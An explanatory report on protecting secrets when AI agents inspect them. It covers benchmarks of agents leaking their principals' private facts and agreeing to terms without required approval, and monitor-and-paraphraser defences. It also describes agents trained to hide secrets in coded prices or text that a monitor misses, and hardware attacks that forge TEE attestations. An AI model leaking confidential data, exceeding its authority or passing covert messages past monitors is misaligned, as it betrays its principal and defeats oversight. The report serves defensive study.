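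Liu deliberately made the opponent harsh. Today's language models often fail to exploit a limit they learn, so disclosing one may do less harm in practice. But a manufacturer could easily use a program to exploit it.

The 17 open-weight models that Liu tested revealed their principal's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model. They also agreed to terms or shared a protected document without the required approval in 2% to 23%. Of the agreements they reached, 48% involved a breach of at least one duty, so a completed deal was poor evidence that the agent had behaved properly.

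The best model got the right outcome without breaching loyalty, authority or confidentiality in 75% of scenarios, compared with 92% for the rule-based agent. The comparison favors the rule-based agent because Liu wrote its rules knowing how the scenarios were made. Liu also ran the models with little or no step-by-step reasoning, which may have led to more careless mistakes. Still, the rules did well enough here to suggest that an inventor could leave the haggling over price to an ordinary program and use a language model only to read the recipe.

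### Secrets under questioning

Larger proprietary models also leak. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, tested whether agents could help their principals without giving away facts that the other side could exploit, such as a tenant's budget. After each reply, a second model that had never seen the private facts tried to reconstruct them. A judge then calculated the leakage:

leakage = Σ(*w* × *s*)/Σ*w*

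Here *w* is the seriousness of a private fact, from 1 to 3, and *s* is how much of that fact the second model could recover, from 0 to 1. Suppose the inventor's agent is protecting her lowest acceptable price (seriousness 3) and the fact that she has no other buyer (seriousness 2). If a reply fully reveals the second fact and nothing about the first, leakage is 2/5, or 40%.

Average leakage per reply was 11.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 19.3% for GPT-5.5. Prompting the models to think about loyalty first reduced it to 16.3% for GPT-5.5 but raised it slightly to 12.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. One leak is enough to disclose the secret, so the risk over a long negotiation with many replies could be considerably higher.

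Training helped much more than prompting. Huang and colleagues had small models write several replies to the same message, and scored each reply by its usefulness to the principal minus half its leakage, using the score as the reward. This cut the leakage of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model far smaller than the proprietary ones, from 37.0% to 5.6%. Its usefulness rose slightly, so it hadn't just learned to refuse. Most of the improvement remained when a different model asked the questions.

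Training also didn't seem to replace leaks with lies. In samples of 500 replies from each model, at most 3.1% contained false or misleading statements, and the rates were similar before and after training. Most of the remaining leaks came from agents volunteering supporting facts. For example, an inventor's agent might justify a deadline by mentioning that her savings are running out.

The same benchmark provides some evidence of how well agents judge value. Other scenarios mixed legitimate evidence with manipulative material, such as made-up endorsements, and asked the agent to choose between options. Claude Opus 4.8 chose the option that the legitimate evidence supported 87.9% of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so 84.1% of the time. These scenarios test whether someone can fool an agent, which is only part of truthful reporting, because an agent could judge correctly and still misreport its judgement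 to its principal.

Agents leak private information even when nobody is trying to extract it. *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) put three to seven agents into each of 200 negotiations, such as a deal to connect renewable energy to a power grid. The agents shared a goal, but each had private facts that affected which solutions it could accept. GPT-5 then read the conversations and judged whether somebody could infer the private facts from them.

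When the instructions listed what to keep secret and the penalties for revealing it, GPT-5 still leaked 25.0% of the private facts, Claude Opus 4.1 leaked 31.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked 50.7%. Without those instructions, the figures were 35.1%, 35.7% and 56.0%. Most leaks were hints. With the instructions, GPT-5 disclosed 5.0% of the facts outright and hinted at another 20.0%. These models are now old, but the problem remains. An agent that rejects proposals without giving reasons seems unhelpful, but every reason it gives reveals something about its principal.

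These benchmarks measure different things, so their percentages aren't comparable. In all of them, the agent has to protect its own principal from outsiders. But after a failed inspection, a buyer agent would have to protect the inventor's secret from its principal, the party it normally tries hardest to help.

*PrivacyPeek* (2026) comes closer to this situation. In 44 of its 1,182 cases, the data carried a label marking it as confidential and restricted to a particular role, and the agent then faced a follow-up question about what it had learned. Only three agents leaked less in the labelled cases than in the others, and seven either leaked more, collected more data they didn't need, or both. The two sets of cases may differ in other ways, so this doesn't show that labels make leaks worse. But a manufacturer's agent that has read "confidential" above the recipe can't be relied on to keep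 it from the manufacturer's engineers when they ask, so filtering what leaves the TEE is safer than trusting the agent's discretion.

### Who funds the research

ARIA's *Scaling Trust* programme, directed by Flashbots co-founder Alex Obadia, has nearly £50 million to enable AI agents to deal with each other securely. The programme has considered conditional forgetting from the start. Its November 2025 plan, *Scaling Trust*, suggested a contest in which two agents share private data through hardware that erases it if their deal fails. The 2026 plan lists "verifiable forgetting" as a new kind of contract. In its example, a citizen shows a lender her financial history, knowing that it will be erased after the decision.

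The programme funds tools, theory and a competition. ARIA's *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026) offered grants of £100,000 to £3 million for projects lasting 3 to 18 months. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the first teams are building tools such as TEE sandboxes for agents and doing theoretical work, including on whether confidentiality can be built into AI itself. If it could, keeping a secret would depend less on how an agent responds to questioning.

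The competition, called the Arena, will take place in a physical space in the UK, where agents will run organisations in a small economy, trading and selling real products. ARIA planned to open it in the third quarter of 2026 but now expects to open it in early 2027. Some teams will earn rewards for finding weaknesses in other teams' agents. ARIA plans to score agents both on completing their tasks and on following security rules, such as not leaking data, so an agent can't do well just by refusing to talk.

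ARIA doesn't plan to focus its money on the broader problem of alignment, which it leaves to others and to another of its own programmes. With Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences and the Cooperative AI Foundation, it is also offering up to $10 million for multi-agent AI safety research (Google DeepMind, *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research*, 2026). The funding covers simulated marketplaces and tests of the systems that agents use to establish identity, build reputations and make commitments.

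## Trusted model environments: limiting what an inspecting AI can pass on

A buyer agent that has read the recipe may reveal it when its principal asks, so the system around the agent has to limit what leaves the TEE. In January 2025, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues at Google proposed a general way to do this in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*. They begin with an old problem in cryptography, in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without telling each other how much they have. A friend they both trusted could look at their accounts and name the richer one. Cryptographers have built protocols that do the same without the friend, and Shumailov and colleagues suggest using a language model as the friend.

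The millionaires agree beforehand on the model, its prompt, the form of the inputs (two whole numbers) and the only permitted outputs, "first" and "second". The researchers call this a trusted capable model environment. It needs three properties:

- **Statelessness:** the model keeps nothing from one run to the next.
- **Controlled information flow:** data can move only along agreed paths, and the participants can verify this.
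- **A trustworthy and capable model:** the model does what the participants expect and is good enough at the task.

An extreme hypothetical example is a model built into a chip. The users X-ray the chip to compare it with its blueprints and put it in a cage that blocks radio signals. The model can answer only with a number from 1 to 10, and it loses its memory when the users cut the power. A practical version would run in a trusted execution environment (TEE).

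Cryptography is better for comparing two numbers, while a model is useful when nobody can define the task precisely. In one of the paper's examples, research groups want to avoid unknowingly competing on the same question, but none wants to show its rivals a list of unfinished projects. Each group encrypts its list and loads it into a shared TEE, where models compare the lists. A separate TEE releases only a yes or no on whether the groups are competing. Deciding whether two differently worded projects are the same takes judgement, as does deciding whether an invention is worth buying.

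Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that these protections are weaker than cryptographic proofs, partly because a request in ordinary language doesn't define an exact calculation. They also wrote that the graphics processors of the time couldn't guarantee that data in memory stayed confidential or was erased after use, so operators would have to isolate the machine and switch it off between uses.

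### A test from the time of Gemini 1.5

To test whether models were capable enough, the researchers gave Gemini 1.5 Flash a thousand random graphs (networks of points joined by lines). Each graph had 5 to 25 points and came with a proposed colouring in three colours. The task was to determine whether the colouring was valid, meaning that no line joined two points of the same colour.

The model was right only 35% of the time. When it called a colouring valid, it was right 83% of the time, but it recognised only 14% of the valid ones. These figures imply that about 73% of the colourings were valid, so a program that always answered yes would have been right about twice as often. The prompt may have contributed, because it numbered the colours 1 to 3 but used 0, 1 and 2 in its example. It also asked for only a yes or no, which left the model no room to check the lines one by one.

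Shumailov and colleagues noticed that models more often succeeded at writing a program to check the colouring. Current models can write and run such a program, so a task like this is no longer an obstacle. Stronger models are also better at appraising an invention, but not at keeping it secret. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) found in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* that ordinary text answers can carry traces of a secret the model refuses to state, and that more capable models leak more.

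### Counting what an answer can carry

The most dependable protection is to limit how many different answers the inspecting AI can give. An output with *N* possible values carries at most log₂ *N* bits on average, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely possibilities.

| Output | Possible values | Maximum in bits |
|---|---|---|
| A yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| A score from 1 to 10 | 10 | 3.3 |
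| A price on a scale with 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 10 |
| Twenty yes-or-no answers | 1,048,576 | 20 |
| A hundred words, each from a list of 1,000 | 1,000¹⁰⁰ | 997 |

Suppose the manufacturer knows that the inventor uses one of 1,000 additives at one of 1,000 temperatures, which makes a million possible recipes. If it may ask any yes-or-no question, it can number the additives and ask whether hers has a number above 500. Each answer halves the list, so ten questions identify the additive and ten more identify the temperature.

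The questions can be independent of each other, because each number has ten binary digits and the manufacturer can ask about each digit separately. Twenty firms could therefore each ask one question and pool their answers to get the recipe.

A single answer can reveal more than the average answer does. If only one invention in a hundred gets a yes, a yes narrows the possibilities by a factor of 100, which is 6.6 bits. A no reveals almost nothing, so the average is 0.08 bits per answer.

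Ordinary software can enforce such a limit. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes a system in which an isolated model reads the sensitive data. As the model writes, the software lets it choose only words that fit an agreed format, such as yes or no. The system also labels each piece of data, and whatever the model derives from confidential data inherits the label. A rule can then allow a yes or no to be released but block free text.

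The limit protects the buyer too. If a dishonest inventor hides instructions in her description, they may change the agent's answer from no to yes, but they can't make it send her the manufacturer's plans. However, Costa and colleagues say their guarantee doesn't cover what an observer could learn from timing or from the order of the agent's actions.

Strict labelling can also make a system less useful. Each result inherits the most restrictive label of anything that went into it, so restrictions spread as agents combine data. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) call this label creep in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. In their simulations, how much usefulness was lost depended strongly on how the agents and tools were connected. Label creep should matter little when one agent reads one document and gives one answer, but it could be a problem for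 recursive inspection, where several agents pass on what they buy.

### What one bit can be worth

The number of bits leaked doesn't measure how much money the inventor would lose. Suppose the manufacturer could test 1,000 candidate additives itself, at $1,000 each, and a working one would be worth $3 million. It thinks there is a 10% chance that one of them works. If one does, the manufacturer will find it about halfway through, after spending $500,000, for a gain of $2.5 million. If none does, it will lose $1 million. The expected value of the search is 0.1 × $2.5 million − 0.9 × $1 million, or −$650,000, so the manufacturer doesn't start.

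If an inspection then reveals that one of the candidates works, the search is worth $2.5 million. That single bit lets the manufacturer find the additive without paying the inventor.

The program should therefore never report that an invention works except by deciding to buy it. If a yes commits the manufacturer to paying a price agreed in advance, the manufacturer cannot learn this valuable fact without also paying for the recipe. A no will usually reveal much less.

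The research groups don't have this protection, because nobody pays for the answer. A group could submit a list with a single project it isn't working on, to learn whether a rival is. It could work out much of the rival's programme by submitting a different project each day.

### Limits on questions and visits

If each answer can carry only a limited number of bits, capping the number of answers also caps the total information the AI can pass on. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) found a similar relationship in attacks on language models. The number of questions an attacker needed was inversely proportional to the information in each answer, so halving that information doubles the number of questions.

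Fixing the question in advance is stricter than capping the number of questions. Suppose the manufacturer may ask only whether the invention meets certain published criteria. If the program always gives the same answer to the same input, the manufacturer learns nothing by asking again. If it may also change the price in the question, it can find the agent's valuation on a scale of 1,000 steps in ten rounds, but it will still be far from knowing the recipe.

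A stateless agent can't count visits, because when it forgets the recipe it also forgets that the manufacturer was there. The inventor can count them herself, because she has to encrypt the recipe with a new key and send it again for each session. But she may not notice if two visitors belong to the same company or share their answers. Charging a fee for each inspection would make repeated probing more expensive. The problem is harder for owners of datasets that many people query over a long period.

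### The first working version

In September 2026, Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, presented what they describe as the first implementation of the idea, which they call a trusted model environment (TME). Their models answer in free text, so the size of the output provides little protection. The system instead tries to keep particular secrets out of the text:

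1. Each party encrypts its data and sends it to the TEE. The system also needs a list of the details it must protect.
2. A model drafts the answer. The researchers trained it beforehand by disturbing its internal calculations in the ways most likely to make it reveal a secret, and rewarding it for withholding the secret anyway. This training changed only a small add-on to the model, with about 2% as many parameters.
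3. Another model, the monitor, checks the draft for protected details, including hints and descriptions.
4. If the monitor finds any, a paraphraser rewrites the draft without them.
5. The TEE signs records that tie together the model, its instructions, the inputs, the draft, the monitor's verdict and any rewritten text.

Longer answers normally take longer to generate, so someone outside the TEE could learn about an answer by timing it. For example, when the model looks for items that several private lists share, the delay might reveal how many it found. To prevent this, the drafting model always generates a fixed number of tokens (the pieces of text that models work with), filling any unused space with padding that the system later removes.

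The signed records contain fingerprints of the private inputs, not the inputs themselves. Duddu and He state that the fingerprints reveal nothing, but this is true only if nobody can guess the input. If the inventor submitted just an additive and a temperature in a standard format, there might be a million possible combinations, and a computer could fingerprint them all in seconds to find the match. She could prevent this by adding a long random number to her document.

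### Leakage before and after the defences

The researchers tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A fourth, Qwen3-8B, served as both monitor and paraphraser. They chose small models so that everything would fit on one Nvidia H100 graphics processor. The models answered questions about a private document, named the categories that several private collections had in common, and answered questions from a private database.

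The questions included ordinary ones, attacks designed to extract the protected details, and indirect requests to describe those details or spell them out. The table shows how often answers about private documents revealed a protected detail, directly or in other words.

| Model | Questions | TEE only | With training | With training, monitor and paraphraser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | Ordinary | 1% | 12% | 2% |
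| | Attacks | 100% | 20% | 3% |
| | Indirect | 64% | 21% | 2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Ordinary | 2% | 6% | 0% |
| | Attacks | 100% | 12% | 1% |
| | Indirect | 49% | 34% | 5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Ordinary | 0% | 9% | 1% |
| | Attacks | 59% | 21% | 2% |
| | Indirect | 66% | 19% | 3% |

A TEE alone did nothing to stop a model from giving away the secret in its answer. Training made attacks succeed much less often but made leaks in ordinary answers more common. In the database job, training also raised Gemma's leakage under indirect questions from 67% to 89%, and the monitor and paraphraser then cut it to 5%. With all the defences in place, leakage was at most 5% for every job, model and kind of question.

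The defences lowered the models' scores on general tests of knowledge and common sense by 0.6 to 5.3 percentage points. Most scores on the jobs themselves changed little, but Gemma's score for naming shared categories fell from 0.778 to 0.638 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Drafting an answer about a document took 2 to 3 seconds, checking it took 8.6 seconds, and rewriting it when necessary took another 29.4 seconds. This is far faster than running a model on encrypted data. Duddu and He cite earlier work in which a model with 7 billion parameters needed about five minutes per token. Fingerprinting the model took about a minute at the start, and the signed records otherwise added less than 0.2% to the running time.

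Rewriting flagged answers takes extra time, and the delay can reveal information. The monitor probably flagged an answer that arrives after 40 seconds instead of 11, so an attacker could tell which questions had come close to a secret. Returning every answer after the same total time would hide this.

In the database job, an observer could also learn something by seeing which records the model read. The system therefore reads every record for every question, which reduced an observer's chance of picking out a relevant record from 63% to 5%. But this takes longer as the database grows, and Duddu and He consider it impractical for more than 100,000 records.

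### Secrets missing from the list

An automatic tool chose the protected details in these tests by searching for names, places, dates, email addresses and phone numbers. If it missed something sensitive, the training didn't cover it, the monitor didn't check for it, and the researchers didn't count it as a leak. Duddu and He acknowledge that the true leakage may therefore be higher. Such a tool would probably not recognise a battery additive as a secret, so the inventor would have to list it herself, along with anything that could identify it, such as its melting point or its only supplier.

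Duddu and He also removed questions whose correct answers overlapped with the protected details. That overlap is hard to avoid when the information is an invention. If an engineer asks why the electrode no longer cracks, the answer is the additive, so any useful explanation would hint at what the additive is.

The results also warrant caution because the monitor and the model that judged whether answers leaked were separate copies of Qwen3-8B. A hint too subtle for the monitor may also have escaped the judge. Even by the paper's count, the monitor caught between 75% and 98% of leaks, depending on the job and the model.

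A small risk of leakage also adds up over many questions. If each answer has a 5% chance of revealing the additive, and the chances are independent, 20 answers have a 64% chance of revealing it at least once. An inventor who allows free text therefore still needs to limit the number of questions.

### Hidden messages in permitted answers

Duddu and He trained their models to protect secrets, but a manufacturer that supplied its own agent could train it to leak them. The agent and its principal could agree on a code beforehand, so that an innocent-looking answer had a second meaning.

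Cryptographers know this problem from the Cold War. Simmons (1998) recounts in *The history of subliminal channels* that in 1978 the United States was considering a way to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The messages would carry digital signatures that the Soviet Union could check and the United States couldn't forge. According to ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), sealed equipment at each silo would report "missile" or "no missile", using a cryptographic module built by the Soviets.

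Simmons, who worked at Sandia National Laboratories, realised that the permitted messages could carry extra information. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) explains the simplest case, in which the code's designers give each message two encrypted versions that decrypt to the same text. The Americans decrypt the message, find only the word they expected and let it through. The Soviets can also tell which version they received, which gives them one more bit. Ten such bits could single out one silo in 1,000. The United States never used the scheme. ScienceBlogs attributes this to its cost, though one of the blog's readers disputed parts of the historical background.

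A buyer agent could do the same with a price. An offer of $300,417 looks like ordinary haggling, but its last three digits can identify one additive in a list of 1,000. A paragraph of text can encode much more. A monitor that looks for protected details would probably miss such a message, because the text doesn't mention or describe any of them.

Narrow outputs limit how much the agent can leak, however disloyal or clever it is. If the program rounds every offer to a multiple of $50,000, up to $500,000, there are only ten possible prices, which carry at most 3.3 bits. The program should also release the result at a fixed time, so that the agent can't use delays as a code. As the missile scheme showed, both sides need to agree on the software that signs the result.

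A secret code is less likely if both sides choose the model together. If they pick an open model that neither of them trained, and both read its instructions, the manufacturer has no easy way to teach it a code. Attestation can then confirm that they are running this model.

Another safeguard is to check a model's output afterwards. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies how to stop a thief who controls a server from hiding stolen data in a model's answers. A model picks its words partly at random, but a checker who knows the random numbers it used can recompute the answer and look for words the model was very unlikely to choose. With an open model of 30 billion parameters, this cut what a thief could hide to less than 0.5% of the traffic. But the paper notes that the check doesn't help if the model is built to reveal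 the data. A manufacturer could therefore train its model to leak an inventor's secrets in code, even if the inventor verifies that the model produced the answer.

Shumailov and colleagues warn that anyone with a copy of an open model can search offline for inputs that mislead it. A dishonest inventor could therefore keep rewriting her description until the model recommended buying a useless additive. The two sides could make this harder by agreeing on several models and having the TEE pick one at random after she has submitted her text.

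## The 2025 attacks on protected hardware

Duddu and He assume that any attestation signed with the chip maker's key is genuine. In the autumn of 2025, researchers extracted such a key from an up-to-date Intel server with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Anyone who has the key can make an ordinary computer pass for a TEE. An inventor who receives a valid attestation from a battery manufacturer therefore also needs to know who has had access to the machine.

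### Three attacks on memory

A computer keeps most of a program's data in memory chips outside the processor, and a TEE encrypts the data before sending it there. All three attacks that autumn used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory chip and its slot and lets an attacker access the traffic between them.

Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed an attack called Battering RAM. It used a module costing less than 50 euros to extract protected data from servers with Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV, two widely used kinds of TEE. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap, which broke SGX attestation with second-hand electronics costing less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek.

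Both attacks worked on DDR4, an older type of server memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes how members of the WireTap team then extended their method to DDR5, the current type. The extended attack, made public on 28 October 2025, also defeated TDX, Intel's newer technology for protecting a whole virtual machine.

| Attack | Memory | Protection it defeated | Equipment | What the researchers obtained |
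|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV | Under €50 | Protected data |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Under $1,000 | An Intel attestation key |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | An Intel attestation key, and secret keys belonging to programs in Intel and AMD TEEs |

TEE.fail got around the protection on Nvidia's graphics processors without breaking into the processors themselves. With the stolen Intel key, the researchers could present an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. They passed Nvidia's check while running a language model application with no protection.

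WireTap and TEE.fail exploit a weakness in how server processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text, so someone who watches the traffic for long enough can learn to recognise particular values. Intel's earlier chips for personal computers avoided this, but they could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel accepted the weaker method to protect up to a terabyte, and a large language model needs memory on that scale.

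The TEE.fail attacker has to install the interposer and control the server's operating system. A customer renting a cloud server can't do this, but the server's owner can. Earlier researchers had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, which made the attack seem unlikely outside a specialist laboratory. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 review by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, puts the time needed at about 15 minutes.

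### How a stolen key makes a false claim

The inventor can check that someone signed an attestation with the right secret key, but if that key has ever left a TEE, the signature doesn't prove that a TEE was running the program.

If the manufacturer has stolen a signing key, it can sign a report containing the fingerprint of the agreed program without running that program. It can also include the random number the inventor has just sent and an encryption key of its own. The report passes all the inventor's checks, so she encrypts the recipe with the manufacturer's encryption key, and the manufacturer decrypts it on an ordinary computer.

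The researchers forged a TDX attestation with nonsensical fingerprints, and Intel's standard verification software accepted it at the highest level of trust. With WireTap, they used a forged attestation to join a test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its data confidential, and received the secret from which the network derives its encryption keys.

Intel can revoke a key once it learns of a theft. But a manufacturer that took a key from its own server would have no reason to tell anyone, and it could use the key for one inspection after another.

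### When the buyer owns the machine

A manufacturer could also copy the recipe without forging an attestation. In another test, Chuang and colleagues read a secret key out of a program running in a genuine TEE, without using the stolen attestation key. If a manufacturer used the same method to copy the recipe during an inspection, the attestation would still be accurate. The agreed program would read the recipe, decline to buy and erase its own copy, but the manufacturer would still have one.

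In the earlier example, the recipe was worth $500,000 to the manufacturer and cost $300,000. With a $1,000 device, the manufacturer could keep the recipe without paying the $300,000, and nobody outside the building would be likely to notice. The limit that Stephenson and colleagues calculated for a safe secret depends on detection, so it would be close to zero.

Neither side should have the machine. If it were in the inventor's laboratory instead, she could read the manufacturer's maximum budget, or forge an attestation that the agreed agent had examined her additive and recommended buying it.

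An attacker who controls a server doesn't always need a device. Tom's Hardware reported on Fabricked, a flaw that let a malicious host on AMD servers tamper with the motherboard's startup software to read protected memory and forge attestations. AMD treats that software as untrusted in its threat model, the list of attackers a product should withstand, so Fabricked defeated a protection AMD had committed to provide.

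### The manufacturers' responses

Intel and AMD don't count the attacks on memory as failures of their protected hardware, because their threat models exclude physical attacks. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel confirms that the attack works on its 4th and 5th generation Xeon Scalable processors and on Xeon 6, but keeps physical attacks of this type out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no fixes, for the same reason. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* takes the same position on attacks like Battering RAM, which make one piece of memory reachable through two addresses.

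These exclusions are old, and they make sense for a company that rents servers from a cloud provider it trusts to keep them physically secure. But customers could easily have expected more protection. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* criticises "exaggerated promises and misconceptions" among the companies that make and use TEEs. Some blockchain networks had let anyone with a valid attestation run a server at home, which gave physical access to the person the TEE was supposed to keep out.

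Chipmakers sometimes fix flaws that their security guarantees exclude. In December 2025, AMD released firmware updates for a different flaw that required physical access, and described them in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* as an extra layer of defence. Memory encryption is harder to change because it is built into the chip. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't fix this part of its current processors with an update, so the weakness will remain for as long as the servers are in use.

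### Newer memory protection

In April 2026, Intel (2026) published a revised table of what its memory protection can withstand. It covers a basic mode and a stronger one called Cryptographic Integrity, which stores a short check value with each piece of data so that the processor can detect tampering.

| Physical attack | Basic mode | Cryptographic Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Reading protected data | Partial protection | Partial protection |
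| Altering data | None | Partial protection |
| Putting back an old copy of the data | None | None |

The stronger mode does little for the inventor, because someone who only watches the memory traffic doesn't alter anything. Intel describes the protection against reading as "partial", meaning that the encryption holds if the attacker sees the encrypted data once, but not if the attacker can watch it change. An agent constantly changes its data as it reads a recipe, takes notes and revises its judgement.

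Intel suggests that programs mix fresh random values into sensitive data every time they write it to memory. This makes repeated values harder to recognise but takes more storage. To protect an inspection, the program would have to do this for the recipe and everything the agent derives from it.

A proper repair would need new processors that encrypt the same data differently each time. The Trustless TEE Initiative aims to go further by building openly designed chips that regenerate their secret key from tiny irregularities in the silicon, which probing tends to destroy. Its work on the signing chip alone will take about four years, so inventors can't rely on these chips yet.

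### A neutral host

For now, the best remedy is to put the machine in a building that neither side controls. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) treats the data centre's operator as a neutral third party that both sides can trust, because physically attacking its customers' hardware would damage its reputation and future business.

The host has to be neutral about the particular deal. A cloud company that invests in batteries, or shares an owner with the manufacturer, would be a poor host for inspecting the electrode additive, even if it is suitable for other inspections.

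*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes the armed guards, biometric checks and surveillance at large data centres. Attaching an interposer there would probably involve several people, any of whom might report it. The review presents quieter methods as a greater concern. A government could order a host to cooperate and forbid it to tell the customer. An insider could also tamper with the startup software, and outsiders can't check Google's by rebuilding it from source code.

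One reader of the review asked whether all this means that TEEs don't work and people should just trust Google, Microsoft or Amazon. The author replied that the data centre fills one specific gap, physical control of the machine. This is a fair answer, because the TEE still blocks much that a normal cloud server doesn't. The manufacturer can rent and operate the server without being able to read the recipe, and an ordinary administrator can't simply copy it from a screen. But the inventor has to trust the host, and choosing a host is now part of agreeing to the inspection.

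### Proving where the machine is

A neutral host is useful only if the inventor knows her recipe is going there. A standard attestation doesn't show this, because it proves "what is running, but not where it runs", as the cloud company Phala put it after TEE.fail. For a long time, a server in somebody's basement could run Google's published startup software and produce an attestation that looked the same as one from a Google data centre.

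This changed during 2026. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* explains how a customer can now check that an Intel TDX machine belongs to Google. Each attestation comes with an Intel certificate containing the server's unique identifier, which the customer can look up in a registry Google publishes of its own servers. A second check ties the attestation to a specific virtual machine. Flashbots has added the registry lookup to its verification software.

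The registry makes a stolen key much less useful. If the manufacturer takes a key from a server in its own laboratory, the key's certificate contains that server's identifier, which isn't in Google's registry. The manufacturer would need a key from a server that Google has registered.

Google's check covers only Google's servers. Intel has designed a more general method, Platform Ownership Endorsement, that lets any data centre sign a statement that a particular server belongs to it. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) compares it with Data Center Execution Assurance, the method proposed in *Proof of Cloud*. Intel's method is simpler but identifies only the hardware. Data Center Execution Assurance also uses a security chip belonging to the data centre to check the software that manages the virtual machines. This would catch some malicious hosts, but the method is harder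 to install. Intel had not yet released the tools for Platform Ownership Endorsement when the Ritual engineer reviewed these methods in 2026.

An industry alliance, also called Proof of Cloud, sends people to inspect machines in person. At its first ceremony, participants checked five machines at two European hosting companies, OVH and Leaseweb (zkVerify, 2025). This method works for a host that won't sign anything itself, but it would be hard to use for thousands of servers because someone has to check every processor.

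All these methods rely on up-to-date records. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach point out that if a dishonest data centre let someone take a registered machine away, the machine would keep passing until its endorsement expired or the provider updated its list. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* adds that a stolen machine would pass too. An inventor could reduce this risk by accepting only recent endorsements, but even those depend on the data centre knowing where its servers are.

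### Splitting the secret among different makers

Stephenson and colleagues proposed dividing a secret among several TEEs so that no single provider can read it. Using processors from different makers protects against a flaw in one maker's design. But TEE.fail worked against both Intel and AMD processors, so someone who owned a machine of each kind could attack both. The machines therefore need different hosts as well as processors from different makers.

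Adding hosts reduces the risk of a leak only if each holds just a share of the secret. Suppose each of three hosts independently has a 1% chance of leaking what it holds. If each has the whole recipe, the chance that at least one leaks it is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. If each has one share and all three are needed to recover the recipe, the chance that it leaks is 0.01³, or one in a million.

The manufacturer might prefer the first arrangement. If three hosts run the same agent on the whole recipe and one reports a different verdict, the manufacturer knows that something went wrong. But this extra check raises the inventor's risk of a leak. Multi-party computation could avoid this trade-off, but it is slow.

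### Three separate claims

An inventor who receives a valid attestation might conclude that her recipe will be gone if the deal fails. That conclusion combines three claims, each of which needs different evidence.

The attestation directly supports only the claim that a particular program ran, and the fingerprint describes that program only as it started. If the program later downloads new instructions for the agent or connects it to an outside tool, the fingerprint doesn't cover them. The inventor should insist that the model, its instructions and its tools are all included from the start.

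Whether the program erases its data depends on its code, so somebody has to read the code. A person can check a short program that starts the agent, passes on its verdict and shuts everything down, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will do by reading its billions of weights. Ordinary software should therefore erase the data, without relying on the agent to do it.

The host can also cut the power before the program reaches its deletion step. A safer design keeps the recipe only in encrypted memory, with the key inside the processor, so that any shutdown destroys the key. Deletion is less certain while the machine is still running. Intel's table shows that its processors don't stop a physical attacker from putting back an old copy of encrypted memory, so the attacker could restore an overwritten recipe while the same key is in use. A signed receipt for the deletion wouldn't rule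 this out, because it would show only that the program had carried out the step.

An attestation describes one program on one machine, so it cannot establish that no other copy of the recipe exists. Someone may have recorded the memory traffic, the agent may have hidden the additive's name in its offer, or the inventor may have emailed the recipe to the manufacturer's engineers a month earlier. She can make each of these less likely by choosing the host, limiting the agent's output and keeping track of whom she has told, but the machine cannot check for any of them.

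## Deletion that rests on a provider's word: a court order and a dispute over a discovery

Most AI agents run on a provider's ordinary servers, not on attested hardware, and customers can't check what the provider says about deletion. If the battery manufacturer's agent used such a service, the inventor would depend on the provider's promise to delete her recipe. In 2025, a court ordered OpenAI to keep records it had promised users it would delete.

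### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times and other news publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's logged answers as possible evidence. When users deleted a chat, OpenAI normally removed it from its systems within 30 days. In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected the publishers' request that OpenAI keep everything. She asked instead whether the company could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted.

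By May, OpenAI still hadn't said that it would. Wang's *Order* of 13 May 2025 directed it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order applied even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it. Three days later, Wang refused to reconsider. In a June objection, OpenAI (2025) complained that the order forced it to abandon its commitment to let users decide whether it kept their conversations.

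The effect on customers depended on their contracts, as OpenAI's chief operating officer explained in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (Lightcap, 2025). The API in the table is the interface that other companies' software uses to access OpenAI's models.

| Customer | OpenAI's normal practice | Effect of the order |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team | Removes deleted chats within 30 days | OpenAI had to keep them |
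| API, standard contract | Removes inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days | OpenAI had to keep them |
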